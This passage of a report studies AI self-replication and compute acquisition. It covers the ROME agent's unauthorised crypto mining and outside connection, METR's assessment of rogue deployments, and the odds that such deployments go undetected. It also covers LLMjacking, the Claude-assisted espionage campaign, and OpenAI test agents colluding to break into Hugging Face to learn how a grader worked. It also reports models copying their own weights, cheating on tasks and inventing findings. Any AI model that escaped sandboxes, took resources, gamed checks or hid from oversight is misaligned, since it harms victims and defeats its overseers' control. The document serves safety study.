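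The critics are right that a model which spreads on request may have no tendency to do so unasked. Air and colleagues make the same distinction and say they measured only ability. For evidence of tendency, they cite studies that put models under pressure. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a group of servers and their operation was under threat or strain. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a comparison group. Both teams designed their experiments to elicit this behaviour, and AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts.

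Palisade's explicit instructions are realistic, however, if the danger is a person deliberately releasing a worm. Criminals have spread worms for decades, and one of them could give an agent the same orders.

The complaint about who launched the agents is weaker. Somebody has to start the first copy of any worm, and what matters is whether later copies can start without help. In most of Palisade's trials, the testing software restarted each new copy. The researchers also tried a version in which the agent had to launch its successor itself. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs (6%), compared with its usual 19%, although with so few runs the difference could be chance. In the chain across three continents, the agents launched every copy after the first.

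The open targets are a more serious weakness, above all in Anthropic's test. An agent that needs no login avoids the barrier that would normally protect the machine. According to Saxton, Zhou and Freeman therefore describe their replication results as an upper bound, and they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The real success rate could lie anywhere between zero and their figure, depending on how well the devices are protected.

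Palisade's agents had to break in, but the researchers had made the flaws easy to exploit. Air and colleagues reply that similar types of flaws turn up regularly in real software, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. Their data support the second point, since the Claude models almost always got in and the differences between them arose later. The experiment is good evidence that a model can install itself on a suitable server it already controls, but it provides only weak evidence that a model could gain control of a well-defended server.

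### How real networks of infected devices compare

Criminals have shown that many household devices are easy to take over. In 2016, the Mirai worm spread through poorly protected cameras, routers and similar devices, forming a botnet (a network of infected machines under a criminal's control). *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) counted almost 65,000 infections in the worm's first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak.

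BadBox 2.0, a more recent botnet, consists largely of the kind of hardware that Anthropic bought: cheap off-brand Android devices such as TV boxes. It is far larger than Anthropic's simulated network, which had eight devices. HUMAN Security, a company that investigates online fraud, put its size at more than 1 million devices in March 2025, and Google put it at more than 10 million when it sued the operators that July.

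These numbers are weaker evidence about a self-spreading AI than they seem. Criminals had infected many of the BadBox 2.0 devices before anyone bought them, and owners infected others by installing tainted apps, so BadBox 2.0 did not have to break into millions of homes. Mirai is a closer precedent because it spread by itself, but it was a tiny program, whereas a 4-bit model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB.

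The devices in a botnet are also scattered. Ten million boxes could form more than 600,000 sets of 15, but very few homes contain 15 boxes. A set spread over many homes would probably be even slower than Anthropic's 0.39 tokens a second, because its boxes would have to communicate over the internet. It would also stop whenever somebody switched off a television, unless the worm kept spare copies of each part of the model. A worm that stayed within one home would usually have to use a model small enough to run on one or two devices.

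Defenders have fought BadBox mainly by cutting infected devices off from the servers that the criminals use to control them, which makes the devices harmless for the time being. Germany's federal cybersecurity office did this for about 30,000 devices in December 2024, but the infection remained, and the office advised owners to disconnect the devices. HUMAN Security and its partners had disrupted the original BadBox in 2023, when they knew of about 74,000 infected devices, but the operation came back many times larger. HUMAN, Google and others then disrupted part of BadBox 2.0 in March 2025, four months before Google went to court over it.

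Zhou and Freeman think a worm that carried its own model would be hard to shut down, mainly because it would need no central server that could be taken offline. They want people to make devices harder to infect, but also to prepare for replicators that never go away, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

Owners would be more likely to notice a language model, though. Criminals use BadBox devices for tasks a viewer may never notice, such as faking advertising clicks and passing on other people's internet traffic. A language model would take up most of a TV box's memory and keep its processor busy for days. Saxton's computer warmed from 54 to 68 degrees while running a model with only 1 billion parameters. Owners would often unplug or throw away a box that ran hot and could no longer play films smoothly.

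Defenders would also have more time than they had with Mirai, which at first doubled about every 75 minutes. Growing from one device to a million takes 20 doublings, which would take 25 hours at Mirai's early pace and two months at one doubling every three days. Defenders could study a worm and warn the public in two months, but the history of BadBox suggests that they could not clean up a million televisions in that time.

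## Computing power inside AI companies: the ROME agent and METR's assessment

Few machines outside data centres can run a large model. An agent that works inside an AI company starts near many machines that can, and it doesn't have to pay or pass an identity check to use them.

### What an agent can reach from inside

How much compute an agent inside an AI company can use depends mainly on its permissions. According to 80,000 Hours, most people who use agents at technology companies give them all of their own permissions and let them act without asking each time, because an agent that keeps stopping to ask gets much less done. Unless an AI company is much stricter, some of its agents can do whatever a research scientist there can, including starting jobs on the company's cloud machines. METR found that agents could obtain roughly as much compute as the person they were working for.

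A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic thought an agent might get enough compute to run about one copy of a frontier model. A model with 5 trillion parameters would need about five servers, which would cost nearly $2,000 a day at Hyperstack's price for running Kimi K3. That can be a lot by an outsider's standards, but it is a tiny part of what an AI company spends on computing.

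Model weights are harder to reach than the GPUs. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each required two people to approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta. An agent that stays inside the company may not need the weights, since the company already runs the model for its staff. But its operator can still switch off the machines it runs on.

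This can happen before anyone outside the company has heard of the model. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gives a rogue deployment inside the developer as an example of a risk that may arise long before release. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that external testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

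### The ROME incident

In one documented case, an agent called ROME used its operator's GPUs for a purpose nobody had requested. ROME does programming and other work on a computer, and an Alibaba-affiliated team described it in a technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025). It has 30 billion parameters, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, so it would fit on a single GPU.

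The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, by issuing commands and reading the results over many turns. Software scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with its own limits on network access. The team's system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

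The first warning came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers hosted there. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other parts of the internal network. Some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do large numbers of calculations to earn digital coins.

The team suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but the violations kept coming back at irregular intervals and in several training runs. They then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the model had started the steps that led to the traffic.

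The ROME agent mined cryptocurrency on GPUs assigned to its training. It also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside machine, which the team calls the most striking instance. Connections of this kind can weaken the operator's control. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks.

The team sorted the unsafe behaviour it found in its logs into three groups: security, obedience to limits, and honesty. It then built training tasks containing hidden security traps, along with examples of how to complete them safely. The researchers also tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

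### What the technical report leaves out

The researchers spend only two paragraphs on the incident. They do not say how many GPUs the agent diverted or for how long, which currency it mined, whether it earned anything, or whether the mining and the outside connection happened in the same episode. They mention a statistical analysis of the unsafe behaviour but give no figures from it, and they include no logs.

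Some of this missing information would help explain what happened. Mined coins go to a particular account. If ROME created that account itself, that would suggest it was trying to acquire money. If the account number was copied from somebody else's code, that would suggest ROME had only imitated or run that code. It would also help to know how often the behaviour occurred at different stages of training, because if it became more common, training was probably rewarding it in some way.

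### Pursuit of resources or a by-product of training

Much of the press coverage presented the case as an escape. Axios wrote in its headline that the agent "freed itself", and Live Science titled its article *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. On this reading, ROME was pursuing resources. Money and compute are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that plans ahead might try to get them even if its instructions do not mention them. An outside connection could also be useful to such an agent.

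Mining would not have helped ROME with its tasks, because a program passes or fails its tests regardless of how many coins the agent has. The diverted GPUs also left less capacity for training. Mining would have been useful to ROME only if it wanted the money for some later purpose and could still access it after the sandbox closed. The team does not report that ROME spent any coins, copied its weights or planned to do either. ROME was also not an especially capable agent, scoring about 25% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, so a far-sighted plan to build up resources seems unlikely.

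The behaviour could instead have been a by-product of trial and error. A model trained on a lot of public code has probably processed mining programs and instructions for remote connections, and it may occasionally produce them when a task doesn't call for them. The team trained ROME on more than a million recorded attempts, and even a lapse that occurred in one attempt in 100,000 would appear about ten times in a million. Training could also have reinforced a lapse by accident, if an attempt that included mining still solved its task and received a high score.

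Other people's code may also have played a part. The team drew on more than 20,000 public code repositories for its training tasks, and public code can contain hidden mining programs. heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the team ruled out planted instructions and any other manipulation, but the technical report is less definite. The team wrote that the prompts had not requested the behaviour and that the agent had started the steps behind it. Both statements would also be true if the agent had unknowingly installed a program containing a hidden miner. The matching times make an ordinary break-in by an outsider unlikely.

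The team called the events "instrumental side effects", but this does not settle the matter, because "instrumental" suggests a means to an end and "side effects" suggests there was no such end. The by-product reading seems most likely because it requires the fewest assumptions, but the published evidence is too thin to rule out the others.

Which explanation is right affects what to expect from stronger models. If ROME started mining by accident, better training and tighter sandboxes should make such accidents rarer. If it was seeking resources, a more capable successor might try again and do it better. Whichever is right, the immediate result for the company that owns the GPUs is that ROME used expensive hardware for an unauthorised purpose, and a firewall outside the training system exposed it.

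### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Writing about later incidents for the technology website Techdirt, Moody (2026) objects to calling agents "rogue" because the word treats software as a person. METR's term "rogue deployment" largely avoids this problem because it applies regardless of why the agents are running without permission. ROME's mining would probably not count as a rogue deployment, since the agent is not known to have set up any further agents.

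METR studied whether agents could start such deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, four of the largest AI developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before answering. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

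According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR combined this with its own tests, which used six benchmarks, four of them METR's, and eight open-ended challenges. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR also used public reports of how agents behaved in real work, incidents that companies had reported privately, and the findings of its researcher at Anthropic.

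The companies had some control over what METR published. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose and could redact or anonymise information about itself. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says no other information of that importance is missing. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to block the report. METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

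Any company could also have left the pilot without public disclosure before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies. It tried not to invite comparisons between them, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant.

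These arrangements are more likely to have made the companies look too safe than too dangerous, so they give little reason to doubt METR's warning that agents could start rogue deployments. They give somewhat more reason to be careful with its reassuring findings, although those rest largely on weaknesses METR saw in the models themselves.

### What METR concluded

METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. On means, it found that they did well when they could easily check their progress, and then they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. They were capable of obtaining the compute available to their user and setting up machines to run more agents.

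To assess agents' motives, METR looked mainly at how they behaved when a task was too hard. The agents routinely cheated or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to look as if they had finished. On one programming task that METR had made very difficult, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

In one case from METR's report, retold by 80,000 Hours, Opus 4.6 was instructed to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account it had been given, but the account had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 noted that only the final output would be scored, so it searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. It obtained computing power that nobody had assigned to it, though only a little and only to complete its task. Agents often work under limits on compute, so more of it would often help them succeed.

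METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. ROME might be an exception if it really was pursuing resources. It also differs from the cases METR usually saw, because mining did nothing to help it finish its tasks.

METR found that the companies' oversight caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could not be relied on to stop every attempt.

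METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to its progress report, agents could not hide a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, and they could not keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR did not find a rogue deployment at any of the companies, and its conclusion concerns what agents might have been able to do.

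### Why starting is easier than lasting

To start a small deployment, an agent needs to complete a few steps, most of them ordinary work for a programmer, and it quickly learns whether each one worked. To keep the deployment running, it must avoid any serious mistake for weeks. It must keep its credentials valid, replace machines it loses, and leave nothing in the company's records that contradicts its story.

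A simple model shows how quickly the odds worsen as a deployment grows. Suppose that each machine has a chance d of attracting attention on any one day, independently of the others. The chance that nobody notices any of them is then

chance of staying unnoticed = (1 − d)^(number of machines × number of days)

If a machine had a 1% chance of being noticed each day, it would have a 74% chance of going unnoticed for 30 days. The chance that ten such machines would all go unnoticed for that long is 5%. Investigators who notice one machine will look for the rest, so a single discovery may end the whole deployment. The 1% figure is invented, and real risks would not be independent, but the pattern helps explain how METR could consider small deployments plausible and still rule out large, well-hidden ones.

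The chance of going unnoticed could rise fast. If better agents reduced each machine's daily chance of being noticed from 1% to 0.2%, ten machines would have a 55% chance of going unnoticed for a month instead of 5%. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, given how quickly AI abilities were growing.

A company's own GPUs are about the easiest for an agent to obtain but among the hardest to keep against determined opposition. Once the company discovers the agent, it can cancel the agent's credentials and turn off machines, all of which it legally controls. An agent spread across many victims' computers would not face a single opponent with that much power.

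### The planned repeat

METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Its list of publications up to 5 November doesn't include a second Frontier Risk Report, though METR has done related work at individual companies.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assesses one part of Anthropic's own account of its risks. The reviewers had only that internal report as evidence, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions.

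METR had much better access for its next study at Anthropic, but that study examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. A new study of rogue deployments might face the same problem, because its evidence would also include details of a company's strongest models.

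Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. OpenAI intends METR to carry out two assessments. One will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the other will test the company's monitoring. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training at which ROME began mining. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

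Neither assessment focuses on how much compute an agent can reach with its user's permissions. In September, the research organisation GovAI recommended that evaluators working inside AI companies examine the permissions and security controls of internal agents. Its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists these among three areas that such assessments should cover at a minimum, and calls for detailed public reports at least every quarter.

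Assessors would face other problems even with better access. Ajeya Cotra, who led METR's report with Hjalmar Wijk, wrote in September that there were still no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also warns that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. METR's finding that rogue deployments would not be robust is more than eight months old, and METR expected it to become outdated quickly.

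## Theft of cloud computing by human attackers using AI

Criminals stole cloud computing long before AI could help them. Their recent thefts are evidence of how fast an intruder can get into someone else's cloud account, what the intruder can take, and how soon the theft ends. A person was responsible for each of the cases below, unlike the 2026 break-ins, in which AI companies' own agents entered outside systems without being told to.

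### The intrusion of 28 November 2025

Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, used account activity records to reconstruct, almost minute by minute, an attack on a company's account at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) begins its timeline when the attackers took working credentials from storage that the company had left open to the public.

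| Time elapsed | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | First attempts to gain administrator rights fail |
| 8 minutes | The attackers gain administrator rights |
| 11 minutes | They create an administrator account of their own |
| 58 minutes | They start running hosted AI models at the company's expense |
| 1 hour 42 minutes | They try to launch GPU machines |
| 1 hour 51 minutes | They lose access and the attack ends |

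The company had made the first steps easy. AWS told reporters that its own services had not been affected and blamed the customer's storage settings, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026). The eight minutes therefore include the time taken to exploit a careless leak but not the time spent looking for one, and a well-guarded account would have taken longer to breach.

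The attackers called hosted models 13 times, trying nine models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Amazon and Cohere. Together, the calls probably cost only a few dollars, but they showed that the account worked.

### Why they got so little GPU time

The attackers tried five times to launch a P5, an AWS machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. Each time AWS returned the error "Insufficient capacity", which means that it had no free machine of that type. AWS uses different messages for a customer who lacks permission or has reached a quota, so a paying customer who made the same request at that moment would probably have failed too.

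The attackers then launched an older machine, with eight 40 GB GPUs, that rents for $32.77 an hour, or about $23,600 a month. They shut it down after five minutes, which would have cost the victim less than $3. Security Boulevard's wording implies that somebody detected the machine, but Brucato and Clark write that the attackers shut it down themselves and that the reason is unclear. The attackers lost access to the whole account within minutes of the shutdown. Sysdig does not say who cut them off or how they were detected.

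This machine had 320 GB of GPU memory, too little to run the largest open-weight models even with a month of access. Mistral Large 4 needs about 500 GB for its weights at 4 bits per parameter, and Kimi K3's weights would have filled five such machines.

The attackers may not have wanted to run a large model anyway. Brucato and Clark write that the attackers' goal is unclear and could have been to train a model or to resell the machine's computing power. The attackers stored a script in the account for training a model with 12 billion parameters, but it relied on a code repository that does not exist, so it would probably have failed at once. If they used that script, its failure might explain why they gave up after five minutes.

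The attackers got administrator rights in eight minutes, but these didn't help with the shortage of chips. A shortage can end when another customer gives up a machine, so waiting might have worked. However, the attackers first asked for GPUs an hour and a half after entering the account, when they had nine minutes left. A thief who may lose the account at any moment can't rely on booking machines ahead and waiting, as a legitimate customer can.

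Stealing the use of a hosted model avoids this problem. The provider already runs the model on machines shared by many customers, so the thief needs only a small share of the machines' time. The attackers had access to hosted models for 53 minutes, but to the GPU machine for only five. An agent that needed only an account with a model provider could have kept working for those 53 minutes, while one that needed its own copy of a large model would have had nowhere to run it.

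### How much of the attack AI carried out

Brucato and Clark believe that AI helped throughout. The attackers' code appeared very quickly and had the thorough comments and error handling typical of AI-written programs. The attackers also tried to enter accounts unrelated to the company, including two whose numbers were sequences of ascending and descending digits. An AI model without the real account numbers might well have made these up, and it might also have made up the missing repository.

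These signs make AI assistance likely but don't show how much of the work the AI did. A skilled attacker with prepared scripts could also move fast, and the comments in the code were in Serbian, which suggests that a person was reading it. Nothing in the report indicates that an agent chose the victim or ran unattended. Sysdig has a commercial interest in frightening readers about such attacks, and it recommends its own product in the report. The timings are more reliable than Sysdig's interpretation, because they come from AWS's records and would be the same whether or not AI was involved.

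The invented account numbers did little to hinder the attack, because the attackers moved on after each failed request. But each failure left a log entry that a legitimate user would have been unlikely to create, which gave defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

### LLMjacking as a trade

LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials to run hosted AI models at the victim's expense. Sysdig coined the term in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who stole cloud credentials from a vulnerable system and had a program for checking them against ten AI services. The attackers apparently meant to sell access to other criminals.

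Brucato's estimate that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day became widely known. It is a calculation of the worst case and does not describe anyone's actual bill. He assumed that the thief used Anthropic's Claude 2 up to the limit of 500,000 tokens a minute in four of AWS's regions, at an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens:

500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

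The average price assumes equal amounts of text going into the model and coming out. Output cost three times as much as input, so the total could be from about $23,000 to $69,000, depending on the mix. Sysdig later put the possible loss at over $100,000 a day with a more expensive model, Claude 3 Opus, according to CyberInsider. There were more than 85,000 requests on 11 July 2024 alone, or about one a second, according to the same article.

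Actual bills have since reached these estimates. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on the company's work for victims of such thefts, who included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the fraudulent charges in some cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) gives an upper figure of $1 million.

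Press reports differ on how fast the charges build up. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says that a bill can reach six digits in six minutes, while Sugue says it takes hours. A bill of $100,000 in six minutes would mean $1 million an hour, more than 500 times Brucato's worst case, so hours seems the safer figure. Either way, the sums are large compared with what an agent would need. At Hyperstack's price, $100,000 would pay for four servers to run Kimi K3 for about two months. However, the thief gets only the use of models, and would have to find buyers for that access to make money.

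Stolen access has buyers. According to TechRadar, Google found some groups that specialise in breaking in and others that pool the stolen access and sell it to subscribers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a similar business. The security company Pillar, where Cohen and Fogel work, set up decoy AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or about 600 a day or more. Automated scanning can produce many sessions from few attackers, so the number is better evidence of how quickly criminals will find an exposed server than of how many criminals there are.

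*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that by 2025 resellers were handling billions of stolen tokens. At the price in Brucato's calculation, a billion tokens cost only $16,000.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft went to court over one such business, a network it calls Storm-2139. Its members collected credentials that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed, used them to enter the customers' AI accounts, and sold access to others. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members built the tools, others adapted and supplied them at various prices, and the users mostly made illicit images, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

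In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed the company to seize a website that the group depended on. Members began blaming one another, and some emailed accusations to Microsoft's lawyers. One of them claimed that a single reselling service had over 3,500 users, a figure Microsoft did not confirm. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

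The lawsuit disrupted this group but did not stop the trade. Pillar's decoys drew their 35,000 sessions a year later, and in November 2026 Google expected criminals to prioritize LLMjacking even more over other ways of stealing computing resources.

### Stolen models that run attacks

In June 2026, Sysdig saw a thief use a stolen model more like an autonomous agent. The model was running on a server that anyone on the internet could use without a password. According to Clark, the thief connected the model to a program that examined a target, looked for weaknesses and tried to break in, and the model decided what to do at each stage. The program sent the model its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could read the program's whole design.

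The first session began on 12 June and lasted about eight and a half hours, during which the thief added and rewrote parts of the program. Two days later, the same program ran for another six and a half hours, with the first day's additions already in place at the start.

All the targets were on private practice networks, so there is no evidence that this program broke into a real company. Clark acknowledges that the program's purpose is unclear and that its developer might have intended a legitimate use, although using someone else's server without permission is still illegal. The case does show that a thief can use someone else's model to run an attack program for most of a day, then return and do it again.

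Clark cites a count of about 175,000 model servers exposed to the internet in more than 130 countries, but many of them are probably small machines. Three of the four open-weight models that the thief's program requested had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Models of that size made mistakes in Anthropic's experiment when they had to carry out several steps in sequence.

Symantec, another security company, found a more ambitious design in the summer of 2026. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent with about 74 tools that was instructed to find exposed AI models, use them for its reasoning, and take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. These actions included breaking into more machines, installing cryptocurrency miners, and reinfecting machines after their owners had cleaned them.

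If the agent worked as its instructions describe, it could obtain computing power, earn money from it and replace what it lost. But Symantec caught the agent with a decoy that recorded the instructions without running the tools, so the recording shows what the developers wanted but not how often the agent succeeded. The figure of 100,000 is a maximum, and the agent might have failed after a dozen steps.

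### What people decided in the 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives much more detail on how AI and people divided the work of an attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it attributes to the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations. The group targeted about 30, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, or about one target in six if a handful means about five.

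Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours examining a target, finding a weakness and breaking in, and a person spent two to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours working through a stolen database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on the results.

The people made relatively few decisions, and Security Boulevard puts the number of critical ones at four to six. The people chose the targets, approved the move from examining a system to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further, and decided what data to take. They also built the system that divided the work among many copies of Claude, and they misled Claude about the purpose of the work because Anthropic trains it to refuse such tasks.

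Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders can't check the 80 to 90 percent figure, which Anthropic inferred partly from the speed and volume of requests. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so it may have missed work that people did elsewhere. Its interests are also mixed, because the report embarrasses it as the tool's maker but advertises the tool's abilities and the company's vigilance. Anthropic had the least reason to exaggerate the errors.

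### How quickly anyone notices

In the November intrusion, the attackers lost access after less than two hours. That account comes from Sysdig, whose business is monitoring cloud accounts, and victims without monitoring will tend to do worse. Google's cases ran long enough to produce six-figure bills. As Clark points out, the owner of an exposed model server may notice only that the machine is busier than usual, because an owner who monitored it closely would probably not have left it open.

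AI providers can also notice attacks that use their models. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign because it went on for so long, then took ten days to work out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. Anthropic does not say how long the campaign had been running when it was discovered.

The time until discovery determines how much stealing an intruder must do to keep going. To have one stolen account working at all times, a thief needs

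thefts per day = 24 hours ÷ usable hours per theft

Running continuously on stolen accounts would take about 27 thefts a day if each account stayed usable for 53 minutes, as in the November case, but only one every two days if each stayed usable for two days. A program that breaks into accounts in minutes could perhaps manage 27 thefts a day for a while, but it would have to find that many careless companies each day, and each theft would give someone another chance to trace it.

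Spending alarms are a fairly good defence against resellers, who use as much as they can before the account closes. An agent supporting only itself would use far less. At the price in Brucato's calculation, 10 million tokens a day would cost $160, about a third of one percent of his worst case, and a large company might overlook that for weeks. Brucato and Clark recommend watching for the use of models that nobody in the company normally uses, and an alarm for this would go off regardless of the amount spent. Google likewise advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of AI services as a critical security event, according to TechRadar.

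### An agent with no human partner

An AI agent could easily do without some of what people contributed to these attacks. Approving a step takes a person a few minutes and is mostly a matter of giving permission, which Symantec's agent was instructed not to ask for. An agent acquiring compute for its own use also would not need to find buyers, the part of the business that exposed Storm-2139 to informers and lawsuits. It would not have to judge which stolen documents would interest a government, either.

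Claude's errors would also do less damage in a theft of compute than they did in espionage. A false claim about a document's value can go unnoticed until an expert reads the document, but an attacker would discover a wrong password at the next login and could see at once whether a machine had started. METR found that agents do well when they can easily check their progress, and much of the work of stealing compute is easy to check. The models have also improved. The espionage campaign used models from 2025, and in Palisade's trials Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than Claude Opus 4 at the work that follows a break-in.

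An AI agent would find it harder to replace a human attacker's independence from the stolen accounts. A criminal who loses every stolen account still has a laptop and can start again the next day. An agent that runs on a stolen account can't steal another once that account closes, so it must find a replacement while the old one still works or hold several at once.

Suppose that each stolen account has a 50% chance of closing on any given day, independently of the others, and that the agent restores its stock to five accounts every night. The chance that all five close on the same day is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The chance that this happens at least once in 30 days is 1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)³⁰, or about 61%. With ten accounts, the 30-day chance falls to about 3%. These figures understate the agent's risk if all its accounts are with one provider, which may recognise the same behaviour in all of them and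 close them together.

An exposed server running an open-weight model has no such provider, but an agent that moved there would have to use whatever model the owner had installed. On most of these machines that is probably a small model, which would be much worse at the long sequences of steps needed to find the next server.

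## Company AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In 2026, agents run by AI companies broke into other organisations' systems, although nobody had told them to attack those organisations. Most of the agents were taking a security test or looking up data. The incidents are the best public evidence so far of what agents take when they need something and what they do with it afterwards.

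### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The largest incident began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on its tasks, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

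An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the test's targets can't be exploited in the way the task requires. METR, which investigated the incident with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found one another on a shared server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

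Ordinary barriers delayed the agents at first. On 10 July, Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots, and some requests to see private datasets went unanswered. By the next afternoon, the agents were running commands on one of the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked machines). According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took passwords and a limited amount of internal data. They also used a machine rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and someone's account at a storage service that OpenAI does not name.

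OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an earlier ExploitGym run, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test (also reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the shared server. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaw it had found, and restarted the tests three days later.

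Hugging Face was the first to report the break-in, on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after another alarm, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it told the public a day later.

By then the attack had been over for a week. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs unexpectedly. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this can't have been a response to it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

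The agents also didn't need the attack to get a perfect score. They had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as correct answers, but they believed a second check would read the record of their work and disqualify them. Many attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this check worked. According to METR, OpenAI used no such check.

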